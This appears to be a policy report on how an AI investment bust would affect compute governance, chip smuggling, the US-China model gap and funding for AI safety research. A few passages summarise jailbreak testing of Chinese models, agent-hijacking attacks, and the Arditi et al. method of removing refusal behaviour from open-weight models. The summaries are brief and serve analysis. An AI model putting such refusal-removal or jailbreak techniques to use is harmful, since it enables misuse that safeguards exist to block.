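Export controls restrict who can buy chips. Since October 2022 the US has required a licence to sell its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. A data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese parent now needs a licence for its chips. Exporting chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or transferring them within those countries, also requires a licence unless the user or its parent has its headquarters in the US.

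In a customer check, a cloud company finds out who is really renting its chips, much as a bank checks its customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US cannot enforce its existing controls without these checks. The new rule makes them hard to avoid, since a data center has to know who owns its customers to tell whether it needs a licence.

Location checks are the least developed tool. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That would show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia hasn't moved to Shanghai, though it can't identify the building.

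### How much a bust would concentrate ownership

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the total, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, so a regulator could learn a lot about both labs from those companies.

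CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world's total, and SpaceXAI had about 550,000, or 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but thinks neoclouds may own most of it.

Suppose neoclouds other than CoreWeave own 8% of the world's compute, and CoreWeave fails along with neoclouds that own half of that 8%. Chips equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s would then change hands. Suppose also that the hyperscalers buy three quarters of these chips in a credit bust, when they still have money, and one quarter in a spending collapse, when they are cutting their own budgets.

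| Owner | End of 2025 | After a credit bust | After a spending collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 77% | 73% |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Surviving smaller neoclouds | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Other buyers of the failed firms' chips | – | 2% | 6% |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Smuggled into China | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone else | 6% | 6% | 6% |

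A credit bust raises the hyperscalers' share by six points, less than their share rose in the boom between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The gain for a regulator is even smaller, because CoreWeave, a listed American company that publishes its power capacity every quarter, was never hard to find. The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI together own 78% of the world's compute before the bust. The hyperscalers and SpaceXAI own 80% after a credit bust and 76% after a spending collapse.

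The benefit would come mainly from having fewer small owners. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's claim that there are more than 200 neoclouds, most of which he expects to fail or merge. A regulator with 100 companies to inspect instead of 200 could inspect each one more often, even if the share of chips it saw hardly changed.

Buyers would probably keep most of the chips where they are. The experts interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect a restructuring or a sale, with the chips and buildings still in use under new terms. Feeley adds that a buyer wants the site even more than the chips, because the median US power project completed in 2025 was finished 61 months after requesting a grid connection.

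The ownership figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI credits chips to the company that controls them, even when outside investors own part of the data center or a lender has a claim on it, according to its *FAQ*. Those investors and lenders could become the owners in a bust. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Epoch AI found it had counted about 1 million H100-equivalents that did not exist, more than CoreWeave's whole fleet, because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category.

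Oracle, the most indebted of the five hyperscalers, could also end up selling its chips. If the other four bought them, a regulator would have one fewer big company to deal with, but if those four were short of cash, far more chips would be on the market than in the table.

### Where the chips could go instead

Hardware scattered quickly after the last two cryptocurrency crashes. Miners had bought large numbers of graphics cards to earn ether, a digital currency whose price fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to under $100 that December. Many then sold their cards. In September 2022 the Ethereum network stopped using mining, and the cards immediately lost their main use. Used RTX 3080 cards, which had sold for far more than their $699 list price in 2021, soon sold for less than that.

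Thousands of miners sold their graphics cards on auction sites, and nobody recorded where the cards went. After the 2018 crash, one small mining company, now called CoreWeave, bought cheap hardware from struggling rivals and moved into cloud computing.

AI chips are harder to scatter than graphics cards, which work in any desktop computer, because AI servers need a data center. Nvidia's largest systems come in racks that weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. But the same generation of chip also comes in eight-chip servers that fit in an ordinary rack, and smugglers have had little trouble moving those.

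Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI used two methods, which gave about 530,000 and 700,000. It took the reported cases of diverted chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false reports and failed attempts, and assumed that investigators catch about a quarter of the traffic. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Both methods rely heavily on press investigations, so they may share some errors.

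The large cases involved companies that looked like ordinary customers. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro routed $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which sent most of it on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. Neither company has been convicted, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not all have reached China.

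Nvidia's checks would be weaker after a chip owner went bankrupt. Nvidia could notice the gap at Megaspeed because it knew what it had sold. It also once sent staff to inspect a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order, though the broker still made the sale. A used chip needs the same export licence as a new one, but its seller may be a liquidator who has never dealt in AI chips and wants to close the estate.

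If a tenth of the chips that hyperscalers don't buy reached China illegally, the table implies about 40,000 smuggled H100-equivalents after a credit bust and 120,000 after a spending collapse, which would add 6% and 18% to Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 in 2025 alone, presumably nearly all new hardware, so far more than a tenth of the unbought chips would have to be smuggled after a bust to match that. The failure of a small cloud company in Southeast Asia also matters more than its size suggests, because Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers and small Asian clouds.

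The November rule requires a licence if a failed American company sells its servers in Malaysia to a local firm. It is less clear whether the rule covers a sale of the company itself, since the same legal entity would go on using the same chips under a new parent.

### Cheaper training and stronger survivors

Lower rents would let more people train large models without owning chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Before that rise, according to Feeley, a SemiAnalysis index of short-term H100 rents had dropped 57% since late 2023, while investment was booming and Nvidia was shipping more and more chips.

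The table shows what a training run would cost at those prices and after another 57% fall from the March level. It assumes each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, half its peak.

| Operations in the training run | At $2.35 an hour | At $1.70 an hour | At $1.01 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| 10²⁵, the EU's reporting threshold | $6.5 million | $4.7 million | $2.8 million |
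| 10²⁶, the threshold in California's frontier AI law | $65 million | $47 million | $28 million |

Regulators set these thresholds as a number of computing operations, partly so that only a few rich developers will cross them. If a training run at the highest threshold cost $28 million, many startups could cross it. This is less alarming than a wave of chip resales, because a company renting out the chips can still check the customer and report the run. But a company with idle chips and an overdue loan may not check its customers carefully.

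Hyperscalers would ask more questions, but they would also have more power to resist regulation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion*. Governments run their own services on these clouds, so threatening to close one of the companies would be awkward. A large company also has more to lose from breaking a licence, so its size could make it either easier or harder to regulate.

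Concentration makes it harder to check how owners use their chips. When OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, CoreWeave knows how many chips OpenAI has and could report it. When Google DeepMind trains on Google's chips, the same firm owns and uses them, so there is no separate company to report. As more chips move to Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all build their own models, a regulator will find the chips more easily but have fewer independent sources of information about what these companies do with them.

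### Who holds the liens

A lien is a lender's legal claim on a borrower's property. When a neocloud defaults, the lenders with liens on its chips strongly influence whether the chips keep running or go to auction.

Some contracts encourage lenders to keep the chips running. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) reports that in 2025 xAI's lenders got the right to take over its Colossus data center and rent it to other AI companies until xAI's debt is paid. McNulty doubts they would want to, because about 9% of data-center chips fail each year and a cluster loses much of its value if the engineers who know its quirks leave.

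The source of repayment matters too. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes an $8.5 billion CoreWeave loan that relies on a contract with Meta, and a $2.6 billion one that relies on CoreWeave's own guarantee. If CoreWeave failed, lenders on the first loan would want the chips to keep serving Meta, while those on the second would be left with the hardware and a worthless guarantee.

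Whether lenders keep or sell the chips then depends on rental prices. An H100 rented for 80% of the year at $2.35 an hour brings in about $16,500. If running it costs $5,000 a year, the lender keeps $11,500, so renting it out earns more than accepting a $10,000 offer within 11 months. At $1.01 an hour, the lender keeps about $2,100 a year and needs nearly five years to earn the same $10,000. Chinese dealers have charged up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled hardware, so the highest offer may come from someone who can't legally buy the chip.

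Feeley expects lenders to be in trouble already. In his example, a lender lends $700 million towards a $1 billion cluster whose resale value falls to $430 million after two years. But he assumes that resale values follow the index that fell until October 2025. If they also followed the rise in contract prices up to March, the cluster would be worth nearly $600 million. The borrower would also have repaid part of the loan by then. Rents for older chips rose again this autumn, so a lender forced to sell now would probably be selling working data centers.

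A fall in share prices would therefore hardly change compute governance, and ownership would keep concentrating at the pace of the boom. A credit bust should make compute slightly easier to govern, at least in the US, because demand for compute stays high, lenders have a reason to keep chips in place and rich buyers want the sites. This doesn't apply to small foreign clouds, which have fewer rich buyers and already leak chips. A spending collapse should make compute harder to govern, because rents fall, the natural buyers are cutting back, and a regulator loses track of perhaps 6% of the world's compute while large training runs get cheaper. If governments had prepared, though, a spending collapse could make it easier.

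### Rules that have to come before a bust

The most useful preparation would be a registry of every large group of chips, listing serial numbers, the address, the legal owner and any lender with a claim. It could build on the public notices US lenders already file for property they have liens on, though these often use terms as vague as "all assets". With the registry, a regulator could anticipate a sale and ask where the chips went. Hyperscalers could supply most of the entries from their own inventories.

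The next measure would be sale conditions requiring the buyer to name its ultimate owner, keep the chips in place unless the regulator approved a move, and check its customers. Lenders who took over a data center would have the same duties as any other cloud company. These conditions work best if lenders write them into loan contracts now, because a bankruptcy judge's main job is to get creditors their money.

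The telecom bust offers a precedent. According to Feeley, Global Crossing said it had spent more than $15 billion on its fibre network, and a Singaporean state-linked company bought 61.5% of the reorganized business in 2003 for $250 million. A Hong Kong partner had pulled out of the bid after US security officials objected, and the Singaporean company had to agree to keep control of the American network in the US and allow government inspections. The officials could impose those terms because a process for reviewing foreign buyers already existed. That process does not cover a domestic buyer that resells AI chips a month later.

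Location checks also have to be ready before chips are sold, because an owner who plans to smuggle a chip won't install the software afterward.

Nvidia might help keep chips away from buyers who would misuse them, for commercial reasons. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as something like a central bank for its smaller customers. In return for its financial support, Nvidia could demand the first right to buy back their chips. Buying them back would benefit Nvidia because cheap used chips compete with its new ones.

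People disagree about how fast governments can act. A commenter on a post by the AI Futures Project estimates that a new US law on pacing AI would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months for public comments. Another commenter replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Export controls can also take effect quickly, as the November rule did three days after the government filed it. But even a fast rule needs accurate records, and one of Kulp's experts warns that a neocloud could fail within weeks.

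## Estimating the shift toward Chinese, state-backed and open-weight developers

Some AI developers don't depend on American investors. A government can keep funding AI for military or economic strength, and a company can keep paying for AI that serves its other business. If American investors withdrew, the US labs would slow down while these developers kept going, and these developers could overtake them. That would depend on how far ahead the US labs were when the bust began, and on how much more the bust slowed them than their followers.

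Most of the serious developers trailing the frontier labs are Chinese. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier labs with dozens of strong Chinese developers. DeepSeek, the best known, grew out of a hedge fund, while Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi can fund their models with revenue from online shopping, games and phones. China could do without any one of these developers more easily than the US could do without OpenAI.

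### How far ahead the American labs are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was about as capable as a six-month-old OpenAI model, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

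The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. More recently, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, took only 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But the model still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index.

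Percentages make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's annual AI review, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of tests, and a test that all the models pass can't show any remaining lead. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set can't measure the gap over time.

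A lag in months is easier to compare with a delay, but its length depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. It also found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. The two estimates can differ because the frontier advances unevenly. When a closed lab releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, even though open-weight models may have just matched a closed model that is only four months old.

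All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so Anthropic's pause on general releases makes its lead look shorter than it is. Seven months is a reasonable central estimate, and four months is a low one.

If followers keep their normal pace throughout a bust, the calculation is simple:

lead after = lead before − (followers' pace − leaders' pace) × length of the bust

In the basic model of delay, where a pace of 1 means normal progress, the leaders' pace is 0.66 during the year of a credit bust and 0.29 during the two years of a spending collapse. A credit bust therefore shortens their lead by four months, from seven months to three, and would eliminate a four-month lead. A spending collapse sets them back 17 months, so the followers would finish ten months ahead. A fall in share prices does not change the lead.

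### China's own share slump

China's own slump in 2026 helps test whether its developers are insulated from investors. By late October the STAR50, a mainland index of AI and semiconductor companies, had fallen 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value, according to Reuters' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (The Straits Times, 2026). Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the US and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centers.

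The economist Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, pointed out that the crash came while Chinese AI's share of the world market was growing. Reuters did not report on the use of Chinese models. Baker's evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account, and its figures show strong growth in the use of Chinese models during the slump.

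| Week in 2026 | Text processed by all models (trillion tokens) | By leading Chinese models | By leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61 | 22 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 87 | 19 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111 | 19 |

Use of Chinese models grew by about 80% in ten weeks, but their share of the total rose only from 48% to 53%. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), an article in a state newspaper.

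OpenRouter measures only part of the "world market". 刘 (2026) warns in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that the figures leave out companies' own services, the big clouds and consumer apps. They also measure the amount of text, not the money spent. American models still earn much more. Claude Opus 5.5 alone took 22% of OpenRouter spending on writing code, compared with 10% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 5% for DeepSeek's most popular model.

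The slump is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the companies Reuters named make robots, chips and optical parts, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were not publicly traded. Liu's newspaper, Yicai, reported in November that 31 investors had emerged in a DeepSeek funding round of around 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), so the falling index had evidently not cut off funding to the strongest lab.

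Z.ai is more exposed. Its market value in July 2026 was $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, and it planned to raise more money by listing in Shanghai. A Hong Kong fund manager told Reuters that the slump would stop many such listings.

State money would soften a Chinese bust but would not replace private money. The third round of China's national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, to spend over many years. That is about 5% of what nine large cloud companies expected to spend in 2026 alone. State investors also sold shares during the rally to hold prices down, so companies cannot count on Beijing to support every boom.

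### Chips and copied models

Chinese labs are more constrained by chips than by money. US export controls would still apply in a bust, so cheaper American chips would help these labs only through smuggling, resale or foreign data centers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on copying could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A credit bust would then leave the US labs five months ahead instead of three.

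The five leading US labs may use about 40% of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies have about 8%, counting smuggled chips. In the basic model, a developer with a fifth of the compute should be about 14 months behind, which is twice the measured gap. Something other than chips must make up the difference. Efficient methods, published research and hiring probably all contribute, and so does distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get those answers from scratch.

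The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

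In July, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the gap. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models block much of this work, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from.

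If followers learn from leaders, slower leaders slow them too. Suppose a share r of the followers' normal progress comes from their own research, and the rest shrinks as the gap, G, closes from seven months, because there is less left to copy:

followers' pace = r + (1 − r) × G / 7

Followers can catch up with the leaders by copying alone, but they can overtake them only if their own research moves faster than the slowed leaders' research. That requires r to be above 0.66 in a credit bust and above 0.29 in a spending collapse.

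| Share of followers' progress from their own research | US lead after a credit bust | US lead after a spending collapse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 months | Followers 10 months ahead |
| Half | 4 months | Followers 1 month ahead |
| A quarter | 5 months | 1 month |

The first row is very unlikely in a spending collapse. Even if China's stock of chips kept growing 2.6× a year, the five US labs would have 1.7 times as much compute at the end. So a spending collapse would probably leave the two sides about level, and a credit bust would roughly halve the American lead.

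A struggling US lab could also make its models easier to copy. Blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions loses the lab revenue, so a lab with five months of cash left may check its customers less closely.

### Whether the new leaders would be more careful

A smaller lead affects safety even if nobody overtakes the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, if the lead fell from seven months to three, the level of safety the leader can keep would halve, which would put pressure on American labs to cut corners.

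If Chinese labs took the lead, their safety record suggests that safety practices at the leading labs would get worse, but not drastically. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, Z.ai scored 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. Anthropic scored 2.67 and OpenAI 2.31, but Meta's 1.10 and xAI's 1.17 were close to the Chinese scores. The index gives credit for published company policies, which may matter less where the state writes the rules.

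Direct tests allow a fairer comparison. In September 2025 CAISI found that, with a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests with or without such a trick, and none of the publicly known attacks for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. But it answered far more sensitive biology questions than US models did, and it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks step by step.

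Chinese law requires developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. Much of that process concerns political content, and it doesn't cover models that a lab uses only internally. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers, lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release, setting capability limits in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down. Staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, but nobody from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot is listed as a contributor. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the report had stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

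State control means Beijing could order every Chinese lab to stop on the same day, without worrying about competition law or shareholders. It could also drive a race that doesn't depend on investors, because a government that wants AI for its army won't cut the budget when share prices fall. The conference study doesn't cover military AI, so it can't show how China would behave there. Beijing could see an American bust as an opportunity, and a shrinking lead could persuade Washington to pay for its own labs. The commercial race would then become a race between states, which a shortage of private money wouldn't slow.

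Gulf governments are a smaller worry. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute publishes the open-weight Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund set up the AI company Humain in 2025. Both can keep spending through a bust, but they rely on chips that need American export licences, and neither has reached the frontier. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, published a frontier safety framework in early 2025, before many richer developers had published one.

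### Models that anyone can alter

Developers protect a closed model by filtering its inputs and outputs and by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and change the parameters that make the model refuse. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity, which they could remove with little harm to the model's other abilities. Further training can have a similar effect. The developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

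The best open models can already do some damage. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, badly protected networks. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps, but their developers can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible.

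A bust would give defenders less warning of dangerous open models, though it wouldn't make those models arrive sooner. Defenders can use closed models to study a new kind of attack and repair their systems before an open model can carry it out. In The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that the narrowing gap between open and closed models leaves defenders less time.

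Suppose closed models would reach a given level of hacking skill in January 2028 and open models in August, giving defenders seven months' warning. A credit bust that lasted through 2027 would delay the closed models until May. If open developers did all their own research, their models would still get there in August, and the warning would shrink to three months. If half their progress came from copying closed models, their models would be almost three months late, leaving defenders five or six months.

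Open models could also deepen a bust. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap open models could do enough of the same work to destroy the frontier labs' profit margins. Customers who had to cut costs would have good reason to switch, and labs that depend on revenue would lose income just when they needed it.

### Whether slower investment levels the field

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models made on small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones anyway. Their starting point is a formula for how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute, C, rises:

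loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute can't reduce a language model's loss below 1.7 nats per token. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss above that floor by only about 10%, so a rich lab gains less and less from spending more.

They compare a leading lab with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Hardware gets 1.4× cheaper a year and algorithms improve 2.8× a year for both, while the leader also raises its spending about 3.6× a year. The leader's advantage, which is the difference in loss, first grows and then shrinks as both approach 1.7. It peaks after

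t = ln[ln(h × a × i) / ln(h × a)] / (0.155 × ln i)

where h, a and i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. With their numbers the peak comes after about 3.3 years. An older scaling formula, with slower returns to compute, puts it at about ten.

Slower investment makes the peak much lower but slightly later. The table applies their equations to the compute growth in the test cases, assuming the slowdown is permanent. It gives the advantage as a share of the avoidable loss at the start.

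| Growth of the leader's compute | Peak advantage | Years until the peak | Years with an advantage above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year, as in the paper | 24% | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| 2.5× a year, as in a credit bust | 13% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 1.5× a year, as in a spending collapse | 2% | 4.6 | 0 |

A permanent slowdown would greatly shorten the period in which a few firms hold much stronger systems than everyone else. That would reduce the risk of concentrated power but make it harder for regulators to watch every developer of dangerous models. A temporary bust would have a much smaller effect. A two-year collapse in spending would leave the leaders with a seventh of the compute they would otherwise have had, which would raise their avoidable loss by only about 36%.

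The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap stayed the same or widened. Their formula describes learning to predict human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text, both of which labs now rely on heavily. Small differences in loss may also matter a great deal when two systems compete directly, as in an attack on a defended network.

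Their model also assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms at the same speed, although the leading labs keep their best methods secret. In a spending collapse, those methods would also improve more slowly, at about 1.5× a year under the basic model of delay. With that figure, the leaders' advantage would still peak at only 3%, but would take about eight years to do so.

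## Estimating the loss of funding for safety research outside companies

Many safety researchers work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. AI labs can't lay them off to cut costs, but most of them depend on grants. The grants come largely from people who made their money in technology, and increasingly from people who own shares in the AI labs, so a bust could shrink their funding too.

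### Who pays for independent research

Thirteen funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. This comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. The figures are rough because some funders give to others on the list and Coefficient Giving's total covers catastrophic risks in general.

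| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors, none of them AI company staff | Unknown | $100M |
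| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | Various | $32M | $138M |

Funding on this scale is new. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, counted only $111 million for 2024, though it used a narrower definition.

There are fewer independent donors than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, provides more than half the total. Moskovitz also pays $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Tallinn pays the rest. The research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, and its main supporters included Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Eric Schmidt, a former chief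 executive of Google, funds Schmidt Sciences. Having several funders protects FAR.AI if one stops giving, but less well if technology shares all fall together.

Government funding is steadier than private funding. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. But public programmes also use money from the technology industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the institute's £27 million Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the $20 million for a US science agency's programme.

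AI companies also pay for some outside research directly. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents. Leading developers and philanthropists set up a fund of over $10 million in 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That fund has announced no grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down, although the labs have more money than ever.

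### Why donors' wealth follows AI shares

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned about this dependence in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), noting that many donors held Meta shares or stakes in Anthropic. An AI crash would probably coincide with falls in other shares and cryptocurrencies, so donors' capital could halve. Option prices at the time implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year. Todd expected a milder funding squeeze than the one in 2023, but thought that cancelled projects would also damage morale.

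A foundation that loses half its capital doesn't have to halve its grants. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a foundation that wants its money to last 20 years can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year. After its capital halves, the same grants would take about 16% of the reduced capital each year, and the money would last just under eight years. A donor who expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come sooner than that could keep giving the same amount. But a crash also tends to make people expect advanced AI later, which makes donors want their remaining money to last longer.

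Anthropic's stock market listing has made far more promised money depend on a single share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources. Anthropic gave 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion, and Anthropic matches their gifts with up to three shares for every one. TechCrunch valued the three together at $156 billion when the shares were at about $95. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth $136 billion. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges aren't legally binding.

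On 24 November, three trading days after the debut, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens* (Sunil, 2026) links the drop to the wider fall in AI shares, which fits Todd's argument. But a day earlier, Anthropic fell while the Nasdaq jumped about 6%. By 30 November the shares were at $98.85 in early trading (Parekh). By TechCrunch's method, the promised gifts were worth $124 billion at the $75.61 low and $162 billion six days later. This $38 billion difference is about 20 times what the thirteen funders expect to give this year.

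Very little of that money pays for safety research yet. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for some of the money. If employees' gifts and the company's matches, worth $76 billion at $95 a share, were spent evenly over ten years and a tenth went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million a year, or $380 million if the share price halved. A bust this winter would mostly destroy money that no organisation has yet counted on when hiring, but a bust in 2028 could hit organisations that had grown to depend on it.

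Some funders are already spending in anticipation of new donors. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends". Its grantmaking could therefore shrink as soon as it stopped expecting those donors.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

Safety research has lost a major funder before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. However, $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, so the total overstates the loss to research.

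FTX's Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. At that pace it would have given at least $64 million in a full year, more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

New grants stopped within days, and recipients had to return many grants made after 11 August. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, decided to give back $1.25 million. An essay competition on the future of AI, with prizes of up to $1.5 million, was also cancelled. Open Philanthropy ran a replacement in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes.

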